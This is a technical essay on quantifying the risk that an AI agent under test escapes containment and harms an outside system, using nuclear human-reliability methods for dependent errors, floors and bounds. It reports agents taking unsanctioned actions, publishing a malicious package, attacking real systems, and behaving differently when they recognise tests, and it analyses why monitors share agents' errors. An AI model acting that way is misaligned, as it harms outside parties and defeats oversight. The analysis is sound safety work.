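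Experiments that follow a model step by step give more direct evidence of rising error rates. Sinha and colleagues found that most models were almost perfect on the first turn of the running-sum test, where models erred more after their own earlier errors. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would complete 15 turns without an error in 86% of runs. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, fell below 50% by then. Reasoning models were not affected by their past errors, and removing earlier turns from the record reduced the effect in the others. The error rate on a long task therefore depends partly on how the developer sets up the agent's memory.

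Researchers disagree about whether the hazard rises or falls as a task goes on, so a developer cannot safely use results on ten-minute tasks to calculate an error rate for ten-hour ones. The developer should either test the model on tasks as long as those it intends to allow or restrict the model to the lengths already tested.

METR's curves also measure whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they do harm. Most failures to finish are harmless, while the agents in AISI's evaluation took unsanctioned actions in order to finish. An agent might fail half of its ten-hour runs without attacking any outside system, so T cannot provide a figure for step C.

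### When the trials do not resemble the use

The rule of three assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real work. Suppose a model acts outside its scope in 2% of the runs it takes to be real, and never in runs it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the developer will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true one. If the model stays within its scope in 300 test runs, only about 30 of those runs are evidence about real use, and the developer doesn't know which. Those 30 runs support an upper limit on the rate of 10%, instead of the 1% that 300 would support.

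The error can also go the other way. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that it was in a simulation, and might have held back if it had believed the internet was real. AISI says its analysis of what the agents in its own evaluation believed "presents a mixed picture". The developer therefore cannot correct the measured rate by always raising it or always lowering it. It can search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report those runs separately, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

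Even a model that treats tests and real work alike may meet a situation in use that no test contained. If such situations make up a share q of real use, then

real error rate = (1 − q) × rate in familiar situations + q × rate in new ones.

Suppose a developer runs 300,000 trials without an error, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the error rate in familiar situations. If one real task in 1,000 contains an instruction of a kind absent from the trials, and the model misreads half of these, the real error rate is at least 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the limit. More trials of the old kind would not reveal this. Such situations can arise through human error, as with the misconfigured prompts at AISI. A developer who tests only correctly written prompts does not learn how the model responds when a colleague writes one incorrectly.

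Drawing trials from real work reduces the problem, and OpenAI's simulation with internal coding tasks partly does this. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to using rates from everyday tasks to support broad claims about a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The objection is sound when the safety case depends on rare and tempting situations, which everyday work seldom contains. It is weaker against a narrow claim about how often the model makes a particular mistake in that same work.

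For step D, the developer can choose trials that match the path, on which the agent believes that its target is part of the test and its written reasoning may persuade the monitor as well. Suppose the developer shows the monitoring model 300 different attacks, 50 of them of this kind, and the monitor rates 21 of the 300 as permitted. The overall error rate is 7%, with an interval of about 5% to 11%, which seems to support the running example's figure of 0.1. But if 15 of those 21 errors were among the 50 matching attacks, the rate for step D is 30%, with an interval of about 19% to 44%.

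## Multiplying steps that depend on one another

To find the probability of a failure path, an analyst multiplies the probability of the first step by that of each later step, given everything that has already gone wrong:

P(path) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A, B) × P(D given A, B, C) × P(E given A, B, C, D).

The rule is always correct, but people often apply it to figures that describe each step on its own. In the running example, multiplying such figures gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 harmful runs in 10 million. That answer is right only if none of the errors makes a later one more likely. The five figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on how an author combines them.

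### From one error to the next

THERP, the nuclear method that breaks a task into small actions, has a formula for each of five levels of dependence. In the table below, p is the chance of the second error when the first has no influence on it. Each formula gives the chance of the second error once the first has occurred.

| Dependence | Formula | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.001 |
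| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five equations as one formula, a + (1 − a) × p, where p is the chance of the second error on its own. The weight a is the chance that the second error follows from the first. It is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Even with low dependence, the second error therefore has at least a 5% chance of happening once the first has occurred, however small p is. So an author gains little by showing that a reviewer errs only once in 1,000 times if an earlier error can influence the reviewer.

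Suppose the same team prepares and checks the test machines, so B has high dependence on A. The monitoring model receives much the same evidence as the misled agent, which suggests moderate dependence for D. The reviewer sees the monitor's low-priority label before anything else, which suggests high dependence for E.

| | Each step on its own | After the earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| A: open route | 0.01 | 0.01 |
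| B: missed check | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| C: agent attacks real system | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D: monitor underrates it | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| E: reviewer dismisses alert | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| **Whole path, per run** | **5 in 10 million** | **3.5 in 100,000** |
| **Expected harmful runs in 10,000** | **0.005** | **0.35** |

Dependence makes the path about 70 times as likely. With 10,000 runs per developer, we would expect one harmful run for every 200 developers if the steps were independent, and one for every three if they were dependent.

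According to Yang and Park, THERP's handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended that later analysts revise them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure them by having students start up a simulated reactor. In one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first action, and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a weight of about 20%. The weights for the eight pairs in their table range from 20% to 100%.

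Each of these estimates comes from only one or two double failures. The table also contains no pair without a double failure, for which the estimated weight would have been zero. If the weight for B and E were 20% instead of 50%, the running example's path would have a probability of 9 in a million, and at 100% it would be 110 in a million. An author who uses THERP's levels should show how the result changes with the level.

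The author also has to know whether p already includes the dependence. If the developer measured B with planted faults, 0.1 is the rate at which checkers miss faults they did not cause, so it makes sense to adjust it. A figure based on routes that the same team had really left open would already include the dependence, and the formula would count it twice.

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that THERP's formulas can break the laws of probability when the first error is more common than the second. Suppose a monitor underrates 400 of 1,000 attacks, and reviewers dismiss 40 of the 1,000 resulting alerts. Even if all 40 dismissals were among the 400 underrated attacks, reviewers would have dismissed only 10% of those, but the formula for high dependence gives 52%. The paper also points out that THERP has no formula for negative dependence, in which one error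 makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has failed to start one pump may take more care with the next.

### Where dependence comes from

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, a method for NRC staff by Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), tells analysts to look for five links between two errors. The actions may serve the same function or system, happen close together in time, involve the same people, occur in the same place, or follow the same procedure. People who work together can share a mistaken understanding of the situation, and a crew that has trained as a team may not challenge it. The guidance treats dependence as complete if a faulty procedure is likely to cause the first error, the second action relies on the same procedure, and staff have no chance to recover in between.

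In the running example, steps A and B depend on the same team, and steps D and E depend on the same cue, the low-priority label. One mistaken belief could link all five steps. Suppose the test description wrongly states that the supplier has sealed off the network. Nobody closes the open route (A), and the person doing the check copies the statement into the record (B). The agent reads that it has no internet access and mistakes a real company for part of the test (C). The monitoring model and the reviewer have the same description and reach the same conclusion (D and E). The Anthropic incidents began with a similar false statement in the prompt.

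THERP is poorly suited to such a case because it adjusts each step's error probability only for the step immediately before it. Nuclear analysts also often overlook links between distant steps. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 16 nuclear organisations. Fifteen modelled dependence among errors made after an accident had begun, but only one modelled dependence between those errors and errors made before the accident. An AI developer who left out such links would miss a set-up mistake that later misleads the reviewer.

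The survey also lists reasons for treating two errors as independent, such as a long interval, different cues, a different crew working under low stress, or a successful action in between. Kichline and colleagues add that the successful action must be relevant. For example, a reviewer who correctly closes three false alarms has not tested whether the description of the network is right.

New information can remove the dependence between steps even when the same people stay in charge, as it did for the Halden crews that recovered after missing their first deadline. Those crews may have had more time, a new clue that their gauges were wrong, and fewer competing tasks, according to He, Andersson and colleagues.

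Before analysing dependence in detail, an author can set the probability of the later error to 1 and see whether the conclusion changes. The NRC guidance suggests this as a quick test. With E at 1 and the other steps independent, the path's probability rises from 5 in 10 million to 5 in a million. If the safety case's conclusion still holds, the author doesn't need to work out how much the reviewer depends on the monitor.

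### When the monitor resembles the agent

Step D depends on C if the monitor tends to misread the same situations as the agent. Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

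Using models from different suppliers may reduce shared errors less than a developer hopes. After controlling for other model characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

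Similarity also affects how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

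These models are now old, but the same pattern appears in newer work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They rated two models as more similar the better a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing a less similar monitor may reduce shared errors without removing them, though Tieman and Markou did not test whether it makes a system of several models safer.

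A developer might instead use several monitors and follow the majority, but a majority can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right. The developer could raise an alert whenever any monitor flags a problem, which would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms for the reviewer in step E.

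A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to detect shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave with high confidence, although the sample was small and the overlap was not statistically significant.

None of these percentages can replace the figure for step D. The 60% and 87% measure how often models that are already wrong choose the same wrong answer. Step D requires the chance that the monitor is wrong given that the agent is wrong, in a task that is not multiple choice, so the developer still needs trials that match the path.

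Suppose one monitor underrates 8% of all attacks but 40% of those in which the agent was mistaken. A second monitor underrates 12% of all attacks and 15% of those in which the agent was mistaken. The first is better on average but makes the path in the running example more than twice as likely as the second. The 40% and 15% figures already include the agent's influence on the monitor, so the author should not also apply a THERP formula to them.

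### Treating a shared cause as one event

Nuclear analysts who search a plant's risk model for human errors that occur together can find thousands or tens of thousands of combinations, which is too many to manage. In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, published the final version of an alternative to checking every combination, called Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*.

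The analyst first groups actions that serve the same safety function or support system. For each group, the analyst writes a short story explaining how one cause could make all the actions fail. If no such story makes sense, or if two groups have the same story, the analyst changes the groups. The analyst then adds the shared cause to the fault tree as a single event and joins it to each individual error with an OR gate, so that each action can fail either for its own reasons or because of the shared cause.

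Their worked example concerns the seals on the pumps that circulate water through a reactor. If the seals lose cooling, they can fail and leak. Seven operator actions help protect them, and the operators have 10 to 30 minutes for each. The analyst reviews the ways operators' thinking could fail and finds none that would plausibly defeat all seven actions, because the operators have several alarms and several routes through the procedures. The remaining possibility is that the crew is pursuing the wrong goal and gives the seals too little attention.

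For this kind of failure, EPRI recommends 5 in 100,000 if the crew has more than an hour to recover and 5 in 10,000 if it has less. Earlier guidance allowed figures as low as 1 in 100,000, and EPRI raised this to get the lower value because the uncertainty is large. The higher value is ten times the lower one because extra staff and the emergency response team may not arrive within an hour. Both values are judgements about trained crews in mature plants and don't come from counts of crews who pursued the wrong goal.

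The pump seals fall under the shorter limit, so the shared event gets a probability of 5 in 10,000. Two of the seven actions are switching the pumps off early and, failing that, switching them off late, with separate error probabilities of 0.0018 and 0.00057. Multiplying these gives about 1 in a million, so the shared event is nearly 500 times as likely as two unrelated errors.

EPRI also offers a shortcut, using the lowest probability of a thinking error among the actions in the group. In the example this gives 1.4 in 10,000, less than a third of the other value. The shortcut makes some sense because a cause that defeats every action can't occur more often than the failure of any one of them. But EPRI's usual way of estimating thinking errors leaves out those caused by having the wrong goal, so the lowest figure may be too low. Thornsbury and colleagues don't choose between the two values,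 but would compare both with the figures for other events and with experience, such as a fire at the Robinson nuclear plant during which seal cooling was neglected.

The account comes from the method's developers, but an outside peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws. The reviewers asked for more documentation of the basis for grouping actions and suggested more testing for hazards such as earthquakes. EPRI also adds a separate floor value to account for dependence that no story covers.

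This approach suits the wrong test description in the running example. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one run in 1,000 begins with a description that wrongly says the supplier has sealed the network, and that A, B, D and E then all occur. The probability that the agent attacks a real system is still 0.05, although the description might well raise it. The probability of the path through this one cause is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, which is 100 times the result for independent steps. Even if the description were wrong in only one run in 10,000, the shared cause would add ten times as much probability as five unrelated errors.

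The developer can see from the story what to fix, which a choice between "moderate" and "high" dependence would not show. Someone who did not write the description can try to reach the internet from the test machine instead of relying on the description, and could find the error before it reaches the agent, the monitor or the reviewer.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics argue that multiplying many steps tends to give too low a number, even when the author knows about dependence. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "the multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people fail to raise the probability of later steps after assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. He also argues that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list produces a lower result. Ten steps at 80% each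 give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, and six stages at 50% each give about 2%. On the same reasoning, Trump would still have had only a 25% chance after passing the first four. By late March 2016, prediction markets put his chance at 75%, which, as the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* notes, would fit probabilities of about 80% and 90% for the last two stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the article, concedes that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, but argues that a candidate who had passed four stages was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities.

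A more disputed case is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As *Power seeking AI and existential risk* summarises it, he multiplied the probabilities of several steps and arrived at a chance of roughly 5% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The six steps are:

- advanced AI systems that can plan and understand their situation become feasible;
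- people have strong incentives to build and use them;
- systems that reliably do what people intend are much harder to build than systems that only seem to;
- some of the systems seek power in harmful ways;
- this grows until humanity loses control;
- the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe.

An online summary, *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, gives 65% and 80% for the first two premises. Their product is 52%, so the other four must average about 56% for the overall probability to be 5%. If those four averaged 75%, the overall probability would be about 16%, roughly three times as high. Yudkowsky worries that modest changes to each step can change the result this much.

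In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to a shorter, three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. He gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen without all three conditions being met. For instance, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use.

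In reply, Carlsmith asked for more detail about such scenarios and suggested some himself, including one in which safe systems are easy to build but people "mess up anyway". He had also mentioned the fallacy in his report, as a critic acknowledged in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The online summary attributes the increase to faster progress in AI than he had expected, so he wasn't conceding that his method was wrong.

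The case is weak evidence that the splitting itself lowered the estimate. Carlsmith's three-step version also came to about 5%, but it should have come out higher if the number of steps were the main problem. He may have chosen its three probabilities to match the six-step result, so this isn't an independent test. But Soares reached 77% with the same three steps, and he attributed most of the gap to disagreement about AI itself.

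Defenders of the method can also point out that the product rule is a law of probability, and that it gives a wrong answer only if the author uses the wrong conditional probabilities or includes steps that need not happen. Erik Jenner, who thinks that models like Carlsmith's tend to give low results, accepts that a careful user can get reasonable ones. Listing many alternative routes to harm is no safer. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which an author slightly overestimates the probability of each alternative and adds them up. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if each is really 2%, the sum is 20%.

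A reviewer can test for both parts of the problem. One test is to ask whether the harm could still occur without one of the listed steps. In the running example it could, because an agent might recognise that a system is real and attack it anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Step C excludes that case, so the product covers only one path to the harm.

The other test is to measure several steps together. Suppose an audit of 10,000 separately prepared runs finds 40 that began with an open route the check had missed. The expected number would be ten if A and B were independent, and 55 with high dependence. The author can replace both steps with the measured rate of 0.004, which includes any dependence between the people who prepared the machines and those who checked them.

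## Setting bounds where an estimate is not credible

The estimate of 3.5 in 100,000 for the running example depends on the unsupported figure of 0.05 for step C, in which a misled agent attacks a real system. An author who withholds that figure may still be able to give an upper bound on the probability of the path.

A floor value is the lowest probability that an analyst may report. The true probability can be far above it, so a floor is not an upper bound, though the two are easy to confuse.

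### Assuming that the step happens

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing the figure for C with 1 can only raise the result:

P(path) ≤ P(A) × P(B given A) × 1 × P(D given A, B, C) × P(E given A, B, C, D).

With the figures that allow for dependence, this gives 0.01 × 0.55 × 1 × 0.23 × 0.55, or about 7 in 10,000, which is 20 times the estimate. If the developer has not yet measured E in realistic drills, the author can also set E to 1, which raises the result to 1.3 in 1,000.

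Manufacturers make a similar assumption under IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical device software. The standard sorts software into safety classes, which determine how strictly the manufacturer must develop and test it. IEC's *Amendment 1* revised the classification rules in 2015. According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, the revised standard still requires manufacturers to assume that the software fails, but only when they choose its safety class. They can use a lower probability of failure when they estimate the risk to patients. The second edition, *Health software*, is still a draft, so the rule may change.

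When deciding how strong the network controls and monitoring must be, an AI developer could likewise assume that C happens, without claiming that every agent attacks whatever it can reach.

The result is an upper bound only if the other figures are right or too high. Suppose the 0.01 for A comes from ten open routes in 1,000 set-ups. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.005 to 0.018, and using 0.018 raises the bound from 7 in 10,000 to about 13 in 10,000.

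Setting C to 1 also removes any difference between agents, so a developer who trained an agent to be more careful would see no improvement in the bound.

### The least likely step

All five steps have to happen for the path to end in harm, so the path cannot occur more often than any one of them:

P(path) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B), P(C), P(D) and P(E),

where each term is the chance that the step occurs in a given run. The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. In the running example, only the figure for A is a chance per run. The other four describe how often a step goes wrong once the situation for it has arisen, so they do not belong in this formula.

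The bound is therefore 0.01, or at most 100 harmful runs in 10,000. The path's probability would be that high only if every open route led to an attack that nobody stopped. An author can tighten the bound by measuring several steps together. If an audit finds A and B together in 40 of 10,000 runs, the bound falls to 0.004, or about 0.0054 after allowing for sampling error. This tighter bound would hold whatever the agent, the monitor and the reviewer did next.

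This is probably the easiest bound to defend, because it needs only one measured figure and no judgement about dependence. However, it covers only escapes through a route that staff left open. An agent could also escape through an unknown weakness, as OpenAI's models did.

Picking the smallest of several uncertain figures is also risky, since it may be the smallest only because an analyst was too optimistic. EPRI's shortcut for estimating a shared cause has the same problem, so Thornsbury and colleagues recommend it only if the analysts worked out all the figures in similar detail. As a first check, the figures should be within a factor of ten of each other.

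### Floors under human error probabilities

Floor values address a different problem, which is that multiplying several small probabilities can give a result that nobody believes. Suppose three reviewers each dismiss one real alert in 1,000, and an analyst treats them as independent. The chance that all three dismiss the same alert comes out at 1 in a billion. With a floor, the analyst reports whichever is larger:

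reported probability = max(calculated probability, floor).

The NRC's 2005 guide to good practices suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) quotes the reason that analysts can hardly rule out every other cause that might disable several actions at once, "even a heart attack". This floor raises the figure for the three reviewers from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

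EPRI proposed several floors to suit different conditions:

| Situation | Floor |
|---|---|
| One simple action, with limited time or possible distraction | 1 in 10,000 |
| One simple, well-practised action, with plenty of time and a low workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, with very long time and many signs that action is needed | 1 in a million |
| Several actions with low dependence | 1 in 100,000 |
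| Several actions with very low dependence | 1 in a million |
| Several independent actions | None |

What separates "low" from "very low" dependence is an alarm that tells the crew to take the second action.

EPRI writes that "none" of the floors others had proposed "is grounded on objective evidence", and that its own values also depend on assumptions and expert judgement. It chose the value of 1 in 10,000 for a simple action to be somewhat lower than a typical probability of equipment failure. This keeps human error from outweighing everything else in the model, but it is not evidence about how often people fail. Of seven responses to EPRI's survey of US utilities, three reported no floor for combinations of errors, and the others reported floors between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2 million.

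A floor would not change any of the probabilities in the running example. EPRI's guidance covers only errors that people make after something has gone wrong in the plant, so it leaves out mistakes in preparation, such as A and B, and errors by models, such as C and D. Only E remains, and its probability of 0.55 is far above any floor. Even if an author extended the guidance to cover A, B and E together, their combined probability of 0.003 would be 300 times the floor of 1 in 100,000. A floor would start to matter if the developer added more reviewers and multiplied their error rates.

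Even then, a floor would not make the result safe to rely on. Suppose a misleading test description leads all three reviewers to dismiss the alert once in 1,000 times. An analyst who applies the floor would report 1 in 100,000, which is still 100 times too low.

Floors can also count one cause more than once. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, describe two combinations of errors, each with a floor of 1 in 100,000. If the floor stands for a heart attack that would cause both combinations, the total should be 1 in 100,000, but adding the two floors gives 2 in 100,000. A large plant model can contain thousands of such combinations.

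EPRI's newer method avoids this by adding one event to represent all unanalysed dependence and connecting it to almost every error operators could make after an accident begins. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) say in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* that the single event removes "noise" that can hide the real contributors to risk. The event still needs a value, and Thornsbury and colleagues say the 2024 edition of the US standard for probabilistic risk assessment requires analysts to define one.

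### A search for evidence behind the floor

The SPAR-H guidance by Whaley and colleagues supports a floor of 1 in 100,000 on human error probability, partly by citing the rate of cardiac death among men in their 40s and 50s. That rate is about 1 in a million per hour, or 1 in 100,000 over a ten-hour shift. The floor may be too high for a reactor control room, where a colleague could often take over. It may be a better fit for a person who reviews an AI agent's alerts alone.

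In *Statistical Evidence of Minimum Human Error Probability for a Single Emergency Event*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) observed licensed crews handling 107 emergencies in a Korean reactor simulator, about 39 hours in all. They counted two harmful actions that no procedure called for. In one, operators wrongly stopped a pump that was injecting cooling water, and in the other they opened a release valve on a damaged steam generator.

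The researchers fitted a statistical model and obtained a basic rate of 0.00044 harmful actions per minute, which rose 26-fold when an inexperienced crew faced conflicting goals. They multiplied the basic rate by the probabilities that the operators (0.5), a regular safety check (0.05) and the next shift (0.034) would each fail to correct the error, which gave about 4 uncorrected harmful actions per 10 million minutes. For tasks that take 30 to 60 minutes, the lower bound is therefore 1.1 to 2.3 in 100,000.

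The result is close to the NRC's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence. A rate of 0.00044 per minute is one error in about 2,270 minutes, so the basic rate seems to depend on only one of the two errors. A single event is compatible with a true rate from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. The floor of 1.1 to 2.3 in 100,000 also applies only if the crew has more than eight hours to spare. With 5 to 15 minutes, the same method gives about 3 in 1,000 for a half-hour task. Two of the three correction figures come from THERP's dependence formulas, which have little evidence behind them.

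Kim and colleagues say their data are too sparse for firm conclusions and present the study as a starting point. An AI developer could more easily reuse the study's idea than its number, by counting the harmful actions during drills that were not called for by any instruction.

### A term for causes nobody listed

MERMOS, a French method of human reliability analysis, always adds a residual term, whether or not the calculated probability is low. As EPRI describes it, the analyst adds up the failure scenarios that the team can identify and then includes a probability for the rest:

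P(failure) = sum of P(identified scenarios) + P(residual).

The residual is usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the identified scenarios add up to 5 in 100,000 and the residual is also 5 in 100,000, the total is 1 in 10,000. Using a floor of 5 in 100,000 instead would have left the total at 5 in 100,000.

In the running example, it makes more sense to add the residual to the probability of the harm itself, an attack on an outside system during a test, than to the probability of step E. Adding 1 in 10,000 to step E's probability of 0.55 would make no visible difference. If the one path has a probability of 3.5 in 100,000 and the residual is 1 in 10,000, the total is 1.35 in 10,000, and about three-quarters of it comes from causes nobody has described. The total is an upper bound only if the residual is at least as large as the true contribution of those causes.

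The range used in MERMOS is for trained reactor crews, and there is no particular reason it should fit AI agents. A developer could instead start from its own record of how often harm came by a route its analysts had not listed. Anthropic's review found six harmful runs in 141,006. If no earlier analysis had listed the routes involved, unlisted routes led to harm in about 4 runs per 100,000 (95% interval 1.6 to 9.3). The true uncertainty is larger, because the six runs came from only three incidents and shared a misconfigured network. The developer will also have added those routes to its list since then, and new models may bring new ones.

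The main weakness of a residual is that engineers cannot work on it the way they can close an open route, because its causes are unspecified. EPRI makes the same point about floor values, which also stand for unknown causes.

EPRI suggests that the analyst find the value at which the conclusion would change, then argue whether that value is plausible. Suppose a safety case can tolerate one harmful run in 10,000. The listed path accounts for 3.5 in 100,000, which leaves 6.5 in 100,000 for everything else. Even without knowing the residual, a reviewer can see that this margin is narrow, because 6.5 in 100,000 lies within the interval from Anthropic's record.

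### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations could fail because of a mistake in the argument, such as a wrong assumption about the network. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose a bound that allows for this. Suppose an author has confidence of at least pL that the probability of harm per run is no higher than qL. If that claim is wrong, the probability is no higher than some worst case qH. Then

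P(harm in the next run) ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

In the paper's example, engineers claim a failure probability of 1 in a billion with 99% confidence, and the worst case is 1 in 1,000. The resulting bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed value. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an approved assessment can be.

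The next table applies the formula to the estimate of 3.5 in 100,000.

| Confidence in the estimate | Worst case | Bound per run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 5 in 100 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The worst case matters most. The 0.01 comes from the measured rate for A, the least likely step, so it holds only if that rate is still correct despite whatever mistake undermined the rest of the argument. The rate would not be reliable if the connection test were faulty. The 0.01 also bounds only this path, so an author who wants to bound every route to the harm needs a higher worst case.

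Refining the estimate barely lowers the bound. Halving the estimate to 1.75 in 100,000 lowers the bound in the first row by about 3%, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lowers it by about 75%. An author with a month to spare would probably do better to ask an independent team to look for mistakes than to measure D more precisely.

Bishop and colleagues also recommend fallback claims. Suppose the author is 95% confident in the estimate of 3.5 in 100,000. If that is wrong, the author is 90% confident that the path is no likelier than 7 in 10,000, the bound with C set to 1. Failing that, the worst case is 0.01. The bound is then

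0.95 × 0.000035 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.0007 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01,

or about 1.1 in 10,000, less than a quarter of the figure without the fallback. The author needs separate grounds for the 90%, because a mistake that ruins the estimate could also ruin the fallback.

Experience can lower the bound too. After n runs without harm, it becomes the highest value that the following expression can take for any q between qL and 1:

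[pL × (1 − qL)^n × qL + (1 − pL) × (1 − q)^n × q] / [pL × (1 − qL)^n + (1 − pL) × (1 − q)^n].

Here q is the true rate of harm if the claim is wrong. A very high q soon becomes implausible as clean runs accumulate, and a very low q would do little damage, so the worst value after n clean runs is close to 1/n. Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference because it uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with the author's claims.

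With 95% confidence in an estimate of 3.5 in 100,000 and a worst-case probability of 1, the bound starts at 0.05. It falls to 22 in 100,000 after 100 clean runs and to 5.4 in 100,000 after 1,000, but it cannot fall below the estimate. More doubt or a stricter target requires more clean runs. Bishop and colleagues calculate that someone with 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean runs to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

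A run counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months, when the developer would have counted harmful runs as clean. The developer should also restart the count after changing the agent, and exclude runs on machines with no physical connection to the internet, because those runs could not have caused the harm.

The confidence level is the weakest input. If the right figure is 90% instead of 95%, the bound that applies before any runs is twice as high. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

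### Too wide to inform, or too cautious to rank

The methods give very different results for the same path:

| Method | Result per run | Harmful runs in 10,000 | Is it an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with dependence | 3.5 in 100,000 | 0.35 | No |
| C set to 1 | 7 in 10,000 | 7 | Yes, if the other four figures hold |
| Least likely step | 1 in 100 | 100 | Yes, if the figure for A holds |
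| Floor of 1 in 100,000 | No change | No change | No |
| Residual of 1 in 10,000 | 1.35 in 10,000 | 1.35 | Only if the estimate and the residual are high enough |
| 95% confidence, worst case 0.01 | 5 in 10,000 | 5 | Yes, if both inputs hold |
| 95% confidence, worst case 1 | 5 in 100 | 500 | Yes, if the confidence is justified |

A bound of 500 harmful runs in 10,000 may be correct, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing about this path from it. The bound comes entirely from the 5% doubt, so an author could have written it down without looking at any of the steps. An author can check for this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the bound changes. If the estimate for the path were ten times lower, the bound would still be 0.05. When the bound doesn't change, the author should admit that there is no useful bound yet.

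Making several cautious assumptions at once can also distort comparisons between paths. With A at 1.8% and both C and E set to 1, the running example comes to 2.3 in 1,000, which is 65 times the estimate. Suppose the developer also has a well-measured path with a probability of 2 in 10,000. The running example would look 11 times as likely as that path when it may really be less likely, and the developer could spend its effort on the wrong one.

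Caution compounds quickly, even when each assumption is only modestly cautious. Suppose the uncertainties about four steps are independent, lognormal and equally wide. Multiplying the four 95% limits gives a 99.95% limit for the path, which is much more pessimistic than the author may have intended.

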